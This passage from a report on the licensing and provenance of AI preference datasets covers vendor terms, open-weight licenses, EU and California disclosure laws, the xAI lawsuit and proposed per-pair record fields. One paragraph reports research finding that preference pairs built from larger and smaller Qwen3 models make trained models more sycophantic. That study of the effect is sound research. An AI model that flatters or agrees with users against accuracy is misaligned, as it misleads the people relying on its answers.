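Disclosure takes the publisher almost no effort but leaves the user to work around the restrictions. As with UltraFeedback, someone who wants to avoid OpenAI's terms would have to replace the judgments as well as delete the responses. A user who reads only the short license label can also miss restrictions. *PreFT* (2026), a paper on training methods, lists Tulu 3's separate instruction mixture as ODC-BY but adds that some subsets are non-commercial.

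Small projects can also disclose the terms they worked under. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) released 500 dialogues and a sample of 300 stories made with Claude. The paper records which of Anthropic's terms applied to the researchers and mentions that the data comes with a notice about downstream use. Readers can see what the researchers promised and decide what it means for their own use.

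For its next model, Ai2 avoided much of the problem. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes preference pairs in which Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, generated the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B generated the rejected one. Nobody judges these pairs, because the method assumes that the larger model's answer is better, which will sometimes be wrong. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, written by a member of the team, the intuition is that a model learns more from the difference between the two responses than from the quality of the better one. If so, developers don't need the strongest commercial model to generate the preferred responses.

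The provenance of such a pair is about as simple as possible, because both generators come from one company under Apache-2.0 and there is no judge model. But Ai2 did not use this method for all its data. In the data for the version of Olmo 3 that answers without lengthy reasoning, GPT-4.1 judged some of the pairs, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 wrote some of the multi-turn ones. Ai2 publishes the individual preferred and rejected responses, so outsiders can at least study them.

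*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) applied the method to small models and found mostly slight gains. A one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, trained with the prompts designed for it, improved by an average of 0.67 percentage points across four benchmarks. The large gains that Interconnects reports may therefore depend on the model or the rest of the training recipe.

The other doubt is about how the trained model behaves. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that preference pairs built from the answers of large and small Qwen3 models can make the trained model more likely to agree with users, even when the data has nothing to do with agreeing. The larger model's answers differ from the smaller model's in more than quality, and training on the pairs teaches those other differences too. A human annotator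 might have marked down a flattering answer, but the size rule always labels the larger model's answer as better.

### Open-weight generators: the Rufus-Air table

Before its final stage, Amazon's recipe trains the model on 9.01 million example conversations from 17 public datasets. For each dataset, the report lists the terms on its page and, in a separate column, what is recorded about where the responses came from. Seven of the datasets are licensed under Apache-2.0, six under CC BY 4.0 and three under MIT, and the remaining one is for research only.

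Keeping the terms apart from the generators makes mismatches easy to see:

| Dataset | Terms on its page | Recorded source | What a user still has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled | Research only; no commercial use | AM-Thinking-v1, an Apache-2.0 model | Whether the planned use is research |
| hermes_reasoning_tool_use | Apache-2.0 | ShareGPT conversations | Whether ChatGPT's text remains, and the users' rights in their prompts |
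| Nemotron-Post-Training-Dataset-v1 | CC BY 4.0 | Prompts include LMSYS-Chat-1M; answers by DeepSeek-R1 | How NVIDIA could include prompts that LMSYS forbids downloaders to pass on |
| OpenResearcher-Dataset | MIT | GPT-OSS-120B, an Apache-2.0 model from OpenAI | Little, as far as the generator goes |

The first row shows that a dataset generated by an open model isn't necessarily open. The people who ran AM-Thinking-v1 chose stricter terms for its responses than the model's own. They may hold no copyright in those responses in the United States, but a company that copies Amazon's recipe for a commercial product would be safer leaving the dataset out or asking permission.

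The table doesn't resolve any of these questions. Chang and colleagues copied the terms from the dataset pages and note that the information about generators does not override those terms. The table covers only the example conversations, not the reward model or HH-RLHF, which are the parts of the recipe that concern preferences. Still, making it required only reading 17 pages, and a similar table would have given UltraFeedback's users most of what they needed to know about its prompts.

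### What open-weight licenses say about outputs

A developer can download an open-weight model and run it without an account, but the license may still restrict what the developer does with the responses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that 17.8% of the models it examined had custom licenses that include rules on acceptable use. Another 3.4% were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate use policy.

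The rules on training with outputs have mostly loosened since 2023:

| Model | May others train on its outputs? |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 (Meta) | Not to improve other language models, apart from Llama models |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | Yes, but a model trained on them and then distributed must have a name that starts with "Llama" |
| Gemma 2 (Google) | Yes, but a model trained on them to perform like Gemma counts as a derivative, and Gemma's use restrictions carry over to it |
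| First Qwen models (Alibaba) | Not to improve other language models, apart from Qwen models |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | Yes, but a distributed model's documentation must credit Qwen |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B; Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Yes; Apache-2.0 adds no condition on outputs |
| DeepSeek-V3, original release | Yes, but a model trained on them to perform like V3 counts as a derivative, with use restrictions |
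| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes; MIT license, and DeepSeek expressly allows distillation |

The name of a model family is therefore not enough to identify the license terms. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), which lists a license for every model it uses, gives Apache-2.0 for three sizes of Qwen2.5 and a non-commercial research license for the 3B size. *PreFT* gives a single, different license for "Qwen-2.5", the Tongyi Qianwen License. If a dataset page credits its responses to "Qwen2.5", any of these three licenses could apply.

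A more permissive license for a new model doesn't change the terms on text generated by older ones. Meta lifted its ban on using Llama outputs to train other models when it released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but the new license covered only the new model, so the Llama 2 responses in UltraFeedback are still subject to the old terms. The same applies to responses from the original DeepSeek-V3.

These conditions probably don't bind someone who only downloads a dataset, for much the same reasons as with hosted services. The *Current Model Cards* paper considers a model's weights, like its outputs, unlikely to qualify for copyright. Meta would then have to rely on the license as a contract, which a person who has never used Llama has not accepted. A company that runs Llama 3.1 for some other purpose is in a weaker position, because the naming rule applies to a licensee who trains on "any outputs"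 of the model. Unlike OpenAI's current agreement, the rule isn't limited to text the licensee generated.

If the rule does apply, it is awkward for preference data. A developer who trains on responses from 20 models, one of which is Llama 3.1, might have to put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name because of a few thousand responses, many of them rejected. Ai2's models are called Llama-3.1-Tulu-3, but they are built on Llama, so the name describes them.

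Whether Gemma's rule applies depends on the purpose of the training. HelpSteer3 includes responses from four Gemma models, and NVIDIA's CC BY license can't change Google's terms. But a developer who trains a reward model on human judgments about those responses isn't trying to make a model that performs like Gemma, so the rule probably doesn't apply. It would be more likely to apply if someone extracted only Gemma's responses and trained a chatbot to imitate them.

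Some licenses for specialized tools are broader. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a Tamil language model that used text extracted from scanned pages by software. One program's license treats any model trained substantially on its output as a derivative, and another company's terms forbid training on the output without written permission. The report argues that a model is not an adaptation of its training data, but admits that this is unsettled and doesn't resolve the restrictions in these terms, which are conditions on using the tools.

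### When the generator had a restricted teacher

Suppose a company trains a model on GPT-4's responses, breaking its agreement with OpenAI, and releases the model under Apache-2.0. A research group then uses that model to write preference data, and a startup trains on the data.

One can argue that the license settles the matter because neither the research group nor the startup promised OpenAI anything, and the new responses aren't copies of GPT-4's. If the restriction followed the text through every later model, few models would be safe to use, because so much text on the web now comes from chatbots.

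The counterargument is that the company can't license rights it doesn't have. For example, if the teacher was a Gemma model instead of GPT-4, the company may have had no right to release its own model without Gemma's restrictions. A startup that picked the model because it was a cheap copy of GPT-4 would also look less like an uninvolved third party to the breach.

For a developer who downloads the data in good faith, the first argument seems stronger, at least in the United States. Google's restriction is probably also just a contract that the downloader never accepted, which weakens the Gemma objection. The main remaining risk is losing an account.

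Toucan-1.5M, one of the 17 datasets in Amazon's recipe, has an Apache-2.0 license and includes text from Moonshot's Kimi-K2 model. Moonshot is one of the companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude. The accusation may not concern the version used in the dataset, but a user has no practical way to find out.

NVIDIA tried to keep restrictively licensed data out of the models behind HelpSteer2 by using in-house models trained only on permissively licensed datasets. It could do so because it controlled the models that wrote most of the responses. For HelpSteer3 it mainly used other companies' models, and it can't vouch for their training data in the same way. A company that wants to keep the behavior of a competitor's model out of its own, and not just to avoid a lawsuit, therefore learns little from the generator's license. It would also need to know which models' outputs the generator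 was trained on.

### What restricted data still offers

In 2023, avoiding restricted data meant giving up some of the most useful material. In the Data Provenance Initiative's audit, model-written text was more than three times as common in the non-commercial and academic-only datasets as in the others. The restricted datasets also covered a wider range of tasks and topics, with more creative writing and more of the less common languages. Part of the difference in model-written text comes from how the auditors counted OpenAI's terms, but a company that avoided the restricted datasets still had few examples of long, fluent answers to train on.

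Open-weight generators have closed much of that gap for mathematics, coding and tool use. Most of the datasets in Amazon's table contain text from models such as DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, and all but one have permissive labels. The model trained on them beats the original developer's version on every benchmark Amazon reports except one. OpenAI helped by releasing GPT-OSS without the ban that applies to its hosted models.

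The only exception is creative writing, where Amazon's model has a win rate of 53.0%, compared with 60.3% for the original developer's version. This fits the pattern in the 2023 audit, although the cause could also be the reward model or the order of the training stages. Creative tasks have no answer that software can check, so developers depend more on human writers and on the preferences of the judging model.

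The clearest shortage is still in less common languages. HelpSteer3 covers 13 languages besides English, all widely spoken, and Chinese makes up 30% of the non-English data. The Agaram team allowed only open-weight models to write the assistant replies it generated for training, and kept Claude, GPT and Gemini for planning, coding and the user's side of the conversations. But an earlier stage of its training included two public Tamil datasets that others had made with commercial models. One is a translation of Alpaca listed under GPL-3.0, which permits commercial use, although the original Alpaca data is licensed only for non-commercial use.

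## What do existing documentation standards and disclosure laws ask for?

The European Union's AI Act and California's law on training data apply to people and companies that release AI models or systems, so neither requires the publisher of a preference dataset to document it. A developer who trains on a downloaded dataset can probably comply with either law without finding out which model wrote the responses. Dataset publishers can choose among several voluntary documentation formats, some of which have room for most of what a user needs to know.

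### Documents that people write

The best-known voluntary format is the datasheet, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed as a standard document to accompany a dataset. According to Mahari and colleagues, a datasheet covers the dataset's motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Most of UltraFeedback's history would fit under those topics. Its creators could list the 17 generator models under composition, describe GPT-4's grading under collection, and explain the licenses under distribution.

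Data Statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018 for language data, focus more on people. The writer explains why the creators chose the text, which variety of the language it uses, who the speakers and annotators were, and the situation in which they spoke or wrote. This would help a user of HH-RLHF judge whose preferences a model will learn. It helps less with UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 is the annotator and a user needs its version and instructions rather than an age and a first language. Data Cards are a 2022 proposal for documenting datasets.

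These documents are voluntary, and Mahari and colleagues observed in 2023 that creators were publishing fewer datasheets. They attributed the decline to the scale of modern data collection and growing scrutiny over copyright. That scrutiny is an obstacle to wider voluntary documentation, because a creator who records a doubtful source may give evidence to a future plaintiff.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has authors complete a checklist that includes a question about crediting existing datasets and stating their licenses. This duty falls on the researcher who uses the dataset, and an author who used UltraFeedback could probably meet it by copying "MIT" from the dataset's page.

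### Records that software can read and join

Someone who merges 40 datasets inherits up to 40 datasheets, each in its own words. The Data Provenance Initiative designed its Data Provenance Card to deal with this problem. Software generates the card from a structured store of facts, much as a reference manager generates a bibliography. For each dataset, the store holds three kinds of information:

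- **Identifiers:** the dataset's name, its paper, its pages on the main hosting sites, and the collection it belongs to.
- **Characteristics:** its languages, tasks, topics, text lengths, format and date.
- **Provenance:** its licenses with links, the original sources of the text, its creators, how to cite them, and how often others have cited or downloaded it.

A developer who merges two datasets can join their dataset cards end to end and then filter the result by license. Joining the cards keeps every entry, which would have preserved much of the information lost when UltraFeedback was copied and mixed into other datasets. But it doesn't resolve conflicts between licenses, so if one dataset is share-alike and the other is non-commercial, the developer still has to work out whether a single release can satisfy both.

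The software also needs each new dataset's licenses and text sources as input, and someone would have to find these by hand, as the Initiative's auditors did.

For preference data, the card's main weakness is that each entry describes a whole dataset. The card has no separate license fields for prompts and responses, and no field for a judge model. Its license field can include OpenAI's terms, but only as a name and a link, and the link may lead to OpenAI's current terms. The date field gives only the dataset's publication date, which may not be enough to tell which version of the terms applied.

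Software companies use a bill of materials to list a program's components with their licenses and origins. SPDX and CycloneDX are two standards for writing one. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) describes work to extend SPDX to datasets, models and the relationships between them. It also describes a version of CycloneDX that treats models as components with license obligations. The industry consortium MLCommons publishes Croissant, a machine-readable format made for datasets.

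A list of components suits preference data well. A list for UltraFeedback would need 24 main entries: six prompt sources, 17 models that generated responses, and GPT-4 again as the judge.

But a format only provides a place to write the license. Jewitt and colleagues note that such standards assume the license information exists and is reliable, and they found the license text missing from nearly all the permissively labeled datasets they checked. They cite, for comparison, a study of three large software package registries that found incomplete licensing in 7% to 15% of packages. The two studies measured different things, so the size of the gap is only approximate. Still, tools have long read the license files in software packages automatically, and publishers may fill in a field more carefully when they know a tool will read it.

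### Who must comply with the two laws

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) contains the full text of California's law, Assembly Bill 2013.

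| | EU training summary | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, including open-source ones | Anyone who makes or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in California |
| Since when | August 2, 2025 for new models; August 2, 2027 for models already on the market by then | January 1, 2026, for systems released since the start of 2022 |
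| Enforcement | The EU's AI Office, since August 2, 2026; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No penalty in the law itself; the state would probably use its unfair competition law |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | In force while an appeals court considers a challenge |
| Does it bind someone who only publishes a dataset? | No | No |

A research group that releases a model to show that its dataset works could count as a developer under these laws. California's definition makes this more likely because it includes individuals and has no minimum size. It also treats fine-tuning as a substantial modification if the resulting model performs materially differently. A hobbyist who fine-tunes an open model on UltraFeedback and offers it to the public therefore appears to be covered.

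The EU has delayed other parts of the AI Act but not the training summaries. Lawmakers postponed rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24.

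Another grace period, for the EU AI Act's requirement to mark synthetic output, has just ended. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), systems already generating synthetic text, images, audio or video before August 2, 2026 had until December 2 to comply. Claude's text is watermarked because of this requirement.

### How a preference dataset appears in an EU summary

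The summary covers every stage of training, including alignment. Developers must disclose different information about preference data depending on how they obtained it.

| How the developer got the data | What the summary must include |
|---|---|
| Downloaded a large public dataset | Its name and a link |
| Downloaded a smaller public dataset | A general description of such datasets |
| Had another model generate training data or feedback | The name of each model on the market, with a link to that model's own summary if there is one |
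| Paid people to label data | A description in ordinary prose |
| Used conversations from its own services | Which services they came from |
| Bought a private dataset | The type of media for data licensed by rights holders; for other data, its name if publicly known, or else a general description |

"Large" means more than 3% of all the public data of the same type, such as text, that went into the model. If a developer used 10 trillion tokens from public text datasets, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. Even at a generous 1,000 tokens per response, UltraFeedback's responses total about 256 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the threshold. The developer could describe it and dozens of similar datasets with a single phrase, such as "publicly available instruction and preference data, partly synthetic".

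A preference dataset is more likely to be named if the developer publishes a separate summary for the chat version of a model already on the market, because the European Commission lets that summary cover only the data added since the original model. If the developer added 5 billion tokens of public text, the threshold for naming a dataset falls to 150 million tokens, which UltraFeedback could exceed.

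Size is a poor measure for alignment data, because a few hundred million tokens of preferences can change a model's behavior far more than one would expect from their share of the training text. It is a reasonable measure for a newspaper that wants to know whether a developer copied its archive.

The rules on synthetic data leave a larger gap. A developer who uses GPT-4 for feedback during reinforcement learning must name GPT-4, because the Commission expressly includes AI feedback used for alignment. But synthetic data that is already in a public dataset is reported with other public datasets, so a developer who downloads UltraFeedback, which contains the same kind of feedback from the same model, doesn't have to name GPT-4 or any of the other models that generated the data. One of the Commission's stated aims is to show whether developers have trained their models on the outputs of other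 models, and developers can easily do this through public datasets without disclosing it.

Developers may also disagree about which uses of a model count. The Commission excludes using AI to clean or enrich data, for example by adding descriptions to images. A company that uses a model to score existing response pairs before training with DPO could argue that the scores merely enrich the dataset. This argument is weak because the scores determine which response the trained model learns to prefer, but the template doesn't mention this situation.

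The template has no field for a dataset's license. The Commission warns that a free, public dataset may still come with conditions, including a ban on training, yet it doesn't require developers to state those conditions or to explain on what basis users or annotators agreed to take part. The Commission responds that data-protection and copyright law still apply separately, and that the summary doesn't replace the information developers already owe people under data-protection law. This is fair as a matter of law, but it leaves the public with no single place to check a dataset's license terms and the basis for participants' consent.

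Developers who used a dataset also provide little help to someone tracing its origins. For smaller public datasets, the suggested description includes when the creators collected the data, but developers may answer "not known" if they can't find out. The law therefore gives developers little reason to demand better records from dataset publishers.

### What the first EU summaries look like

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz could find only four published summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored each document on up to 242 criteria, such as whether the developer had given a contact address, and weighted the criteria by importance.

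Two of the five developers lost marks for transparency in the section on synthetic data. Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3 left out the field for generators available on the market and put the information in the next field, which is for other models. That section scored 60% for transparency and zero for usefulness. Microsoft's scored 9% and zero. The other three developers scored 100% for transparency, but Blankvoort and colleagues skip questions that don't apply, so a developer who reports using no synthetic data can get full marks. The scores also measure how well a developer completed the form, not whether the answers are accurate, so a high-scoring summary could still be false.

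AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* indicates that the research group behind the study had many more public summaries to examine by August. The group had trouble finding even the published ones, and came across Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's pages more or less by accident. Summaries this hard for specialists to find won't help an annotator who wonders where her work ended up.

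### California's twelve items

Developers covered by AB 2013 must post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their own websites. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* lists twelve items:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. how many data points they contain, in ranges if the developer prefers
4. the types of data points, or the types of labels
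5. whether any of the data is protected by copyright, trademark or patent, or all of it is in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether and why the developer cleaned or modified them
10. when the data was collected
11. when the developer first used the datasets
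12. whether the developer used synthetic data generation

The fourth item suits preference data, since a developer would have to say that the labels are choices between responses. Answers to several other items are less informative than they seem. Nearly every alignment dataset contains some text that a person wrote and may own, so most developers will have to answer yes to the copyright question. A developer who licensed a dataset doesn't have to say under which license. And a developer who names UltraFeedback's creators as the source has arguably satisfied the first item without mentioning ShareGPT or GPT-4.

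The twelfth item may not cover most model-written responses. AGORA's copy of the law defines synthetic data generation as using "seed data" to create artificial data that shares some of the seed data's statistical characteristics. Evol-Instruct's rewritten prompts fit that definition. GPT-4's answer to a prompt doesn't much resemble the prompt, and a numerical score resembles it even less. A cautious developer would still answer yes to the item, but the law doesn't require anyone to name the generator.

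The law is usefully broader than the EU's because it counts testing and validation as "training", so developers must also describe the datasets they used to evaluate a system. If developers named individual datasets, a reader could in principle check the training and evaluation datasets for overlap, such as the TruthfulQA questions in UltraFeedback.

So far the largest developers have not been that specific. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships, users and human trainers, and synthetic data. xAI's disclosure is similarly general.

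### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued to stop California from enforcing the law against it. The company argues that the state is compelling it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that forcing it to reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property. California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, of a kind that states may require from businesses.

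In March 2026, federal district judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, quotes the court's reasoning that the disclosures help people choose between models and are therefore closer to commercial information than to political speech. Courts apply a less demanding test to rules about commercial information. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that the court also complained of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

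xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on November 18. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that the institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, filed in favor of a relaxed test for accurate disclosures about commercial products. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI, so developers must still comply. The appeal concerns only temporary relief for xAI, and the constitutional questions would remain open even if the company won.

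xAI's argument about trade secrets has some force even for public datasets. Anyone can download UltraFeedback, but a list of which 20 open datasets a successful developer chose would save its rivals a good deal of experimenting. The argument is much weaker against a general statement that the developer used preference data with responses from other companies' models. Since AB 2013 requires no more than a high-level summary, California can defend it more easily than a law that made developers list every dataset and generator. The same vagueness makes the summaries nearly useless for tracing a license.

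### Six questions about a preference dataset

The table compares the Data Provenance Card and the two laws on six facts that a user of a preference dataset would want to know. The EU template has two columns because its requirements depend heavily on whether the developer made the data or downloaded it.

| Question | Data Provenance Card | EU template: developer made or commissioned the data | EU template: developer downloaded a public dataset | California AB 2013 |
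|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the responses, and which version? | The source of the text, including models; no field for the version | The model's name; no explicit request for the version | No | Only whether the developer used synthetic data generation |
| Which vendor terms applied when the model generated them? | The terms' name and a link, but not the version in force | No | No | No |
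| Which model judged them? | No separate field | Yes, if the feedback counts as synthetic data | No | No |
| Which earlier datasets went into it? | The original sources of the text | No, but a link to the generator's own summary if available | No; only the downloaded dataset's name, if it is large | The "sources or owners" of the datasets, with no rule on how far back to go |
| Which license covers each component? | One or more licenses for the dataset as a whole | No | No | Only whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets |
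| On what basis did people consent? | No | No | No | No; only whether the data includes personal information |

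## What should the record for a preference dataset contain, and who would keep it?

A useful record would state where each prompt, response and judgment came from and under which conditions, and it would stay attached to every pair. The dataset's creators have to write most of it, because only they know which model they called, when, and through which account. Hosting sites and conferences are best placed to require it. People who publish datasets tend to fill in the required fields and skip the rest, and software cannot recover information that nobody recorded.

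### Ten fields

Much of the record would extend formats that already exist. For 2026, NeurIPS requires a Croissant file for each dataset submitted to its datasets track. The file must include the license, whether any of the data is synthetic, links to the source datasets, and how the creators collected and annotated the data, including any models they used. Datasheets include a question about whether outsiders have imposed restrictions on the dataset "or any instances in it", according to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025). The template in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024) has fields for a point of contact and for whether people or machines produced the text. The NeurIPS paper checklist, reproduced in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), includes an instruction to discuss whether and how authors obtained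 consent.

| Field | Failure it would prevent | In an existing format? |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the prompt and its license | Alpaca's non-commercial license disappeared before prompts derived from it reached UltraFeedback | Yes, for the dataset as a whole |
| Model and exact version behind each response | "Qwen2.5" can mean any of three licenses, and UltraFeedback's binarized copy names no generators | Yes for the generator, but not response by response |
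| Date of generation and terms then in force | OpenAI changed its terms during 2023, so the terms behind an undated response are uncertain | Collection period only |
| Judge model and its terms | UltraFeedback's MIT label doesn't reveal that GPT-4 made every judgment | Yes for the judge; its terms fit only under a general question |
| Conditions of human annotation | In HH-RLHF, a click could mean "more helpful" or "more harmful" | Yes for the instructions, but not for who owns the annotators' text |
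| Version of each upstream dataset | A conversation deleted from WildChat can survive in datasets built on an older version | Yes for links, rarely for versions |
| License text and notices | More than 96% of permissively labeled datasets lacked the license text | Croissant has a license field, which usually holds a link |
| Basis for consent | Nobody asked ShareGPT's users before their chats became a dataset | Yes, for the dataset as a whole |
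| Contact for withdrawal | Someone who wants a ShareGPT conversation removed must track down every uploader | A general contact, but rarely a removal procedure |
| Change log | Users of a copy can't tell what the original's creators have since removed | Partly: hosting sites keep a history of file changes |

None of these formats has a place for the version of a vendor's terms in force on the day a response was generated, or for the agreement that settles who owns an annotator's explanation. None requires the information for each pair. Those parts of the table are inferred from the failures, and their value to users is untested.

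Some papers already record this kind of detail. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) gives the license for each of its three judge models, including Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. For one source, it identifies the exact repository version, notes that the repository has no license file, and states that the data was analyzed but not republished. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) uses one-letter codes to show whether its preference data came from observing a decision directly, extracting it from records, matching it across collections, or using a model.

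### One pair, filled in

Suppose a research group takes a prompt from a public chat log, generates two answers with two open-weight models, and uses a commercial model to judge which is better. The prompt is "My landlord is keeping my deposit to repaint the flat. What should I write to him?" The group, the chat log and the judge are invented, but the two response models and their licenses are real.

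| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt source and license | OpenLog, conversation 48213, first message. ODC-BY covers the database, and the site's terms let OpenLog license users' text to others |
| Generators | Response A: Qwen3.6-27B, Apache-2.0. Response B: GPT-OSS-120B, Apache-2.0 |
| Date and terms | Both responses: June 3, 2026, on the group's own computers. The group accepted no vendor terms for them |
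| Judge and its terms | Arbiter 4, May 2026 version, chose A on June 9, 2026. The group accepted the vendor's terms of May 1, 2026 (copy attached), which bar customers from training competing models on outputs |
| Human annotation | None. A member of the group wrote the judge's instructions (copy attached) |
| Upstream versions | OpenLog 1.2 |
| License text and notices | Full ODC-BY text and OpenLog's notices included |
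| Consent basis | Before typing, the user accepted a notice that OpenLog would publish the chat and that others might train models on it |
| Withdrawal contact | The group's removal address. The user quotes a code that OpenLog displayed at the end of the chat |
| Change log | August 2, 2026: deleted a street address from the prompt. Responses and judgment unchanged |

A company that wants to avoid the vendor's terms could keep the prompt and both responses and have another judge choose between them. The dataset's page would accurately list the license as "ODC-BY", but the company couldn't learn any of this from that label.

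The conversation number should mean nothing to anyone but OpenLog, unlike the Reddit post IDs in Stanford Human Preferences.

The group could describe each model, source and set of terms once and mark each pair with short codes, rather than repeat these entries in full for every pair. Ten two-character codes per pair would add about 7 MB to a dataset with 340,000 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback.

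### Why each pair needs its own entry

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, and 20% of the responses come from a model whose terms a user wants to avoid. If those responses are spread independently, about 6,400 pairs (0.8 × 0.8, or 64%) have both responses from other models. How many of those pairs the user can keep unchanged depends on the judge.

| Who judged the pairs | Pairs with no restricted response | Pairs with no restricted response or judgment |
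|---|---|---|
| Humans or an unrestricted model | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| A restricted model judged a random half | 6,400 | 3,200 |
| A restricted model judged all of them | 6,400 | 0 |

All three datasets could have the same one-line license. A user of the first dataset needs only to filter the file. Filtering the third leaves nothing, but the user could still keep 6,400 response pairs and have them judged again.

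A note on the dataset's page that 20% of responses come from the restricted model would help only a little, because users couldn't tell from it which pairs to keep. The share of pairs free of those responses could range from 60%, if no pair contained two of them, to 80%, if they always appeared together.

Labels on individual responses are even more useful when a dataset has several scored responses to each prompt. With four independent responses per prompt, only 41% of prompts would have no restricted responses, but about 97% would have at least two unrestricted ones, enough to form a pair.

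Even a careful team can usually disclose the provenance of other people's data only at the dataset level. In their report on Amazon's training recipe, Chang and colleagues say that several of the merged datasets they used include text from DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B, but they don't say which model wrote which response.

### Why publishers leave fields blank

Publishers have an incentive to write only "synthetic data", because a record of the model, the date and the accepted terms provides much of the evidence for a breach-of-contract claim against them. Disclosure can also make a dataset look worse than its competitors. For example, NEXUS lowered UltraFeedback's class partly because its creators had named GPT-4. Users can weaken the incentive to withhold details by treating a blank field as a bigger risk than a known restriction.

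Documentation also takes time, which is usually unpaid. In an experiment reported in *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed documentation pages for 42 popular models that had little or none, spending about 40 minutes on each. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) counted 1,028,533 dataset repositories on Hugging Face. At 40 minutes each, documenting them all would take one person about 340 years of full-time work.

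Most of those datasets have few users, though. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, found that 82 datasets accounted for 80% of downloads in early 2023. Writing 82 pages at 40 minutes each would take about 55 hours. A full record of a preference dataset would take longer than a general description, especially if the creators kept no logs. Even so, documenting the most popular datasets is clearly feasible.

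Publishers have little reason to make the effort, because hosting sites accept a license label without evidence. Jewitt and colleagues found that 97% of Hugging Face datasets and models kept their licensing information in the general description page rather than in a separate license file. Companies with plenty of lawyers also omit licensing documents. The researchers checked 462 permissively labeled datasets and models from 15 of the site's most-followed organizations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, and only seven had both the license text and a copyright notice.

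### What gets the fields filled in

Providing a template doesn't ensure a complete record. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 dataset pages on Hugging Face, where the standard template supplied the main headings. More than half of the template's subsections were empty on at least 57% of the pages, and only 18% of pages identified who had produced the source text.

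Later figures are no more encouraging. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found that 71.1% of dataset repositories had a description page by September 2026, but they didn't check whether the pages were useful. They cite a study by Kapitsaki, which found that 3.47% of the pages for 11,682 popular datasets described the source data.

Fields that software fills in are far more complete than those left to people. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) examined 554,300 Hugging Face datasets. All had a creation date, which the site adds automatically, but only 10.2% listed a language and 12.9% a task. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern in model pages. Few had a section on environmental impact, and model-building tools apparently wrote 84.8% of those.

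Software that works only from published pages misses whatever those pages leave out. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) assessed automatically generated bills of materials for 97,940 models. The bills mostly included basic facts about the components but often lacked information that depends on documentation.

The record is easiest to make while the creators are generating the data. The script that requests a response already contains the model's name and the prompt, and it can save the date and model version along with the answer. The creators can save a copy of the vendor's terms by hand when the project starts and again whenever the vendor changes them.

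#### Conferences

Requirements seem to work better than encouragement. In 2025, NeurIPS began requiring Croissant files for new datasets. NeurIPS reviewed that year's track and found that license information was missing from 11.9% of initial submissions. By comparison, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite a finding that 72.4% of datasets on Hugging Face have no declared machine-readable license.

The requirement probably made a difference. Researchers submitting to a leading conference may be more careful than the average uploader, but few of them filled in the optional "Responsible AI" fields, which cover matters such as data collection and bias. Those fields may also be left empty more often because hosting sites automatically generate only the basic ones.

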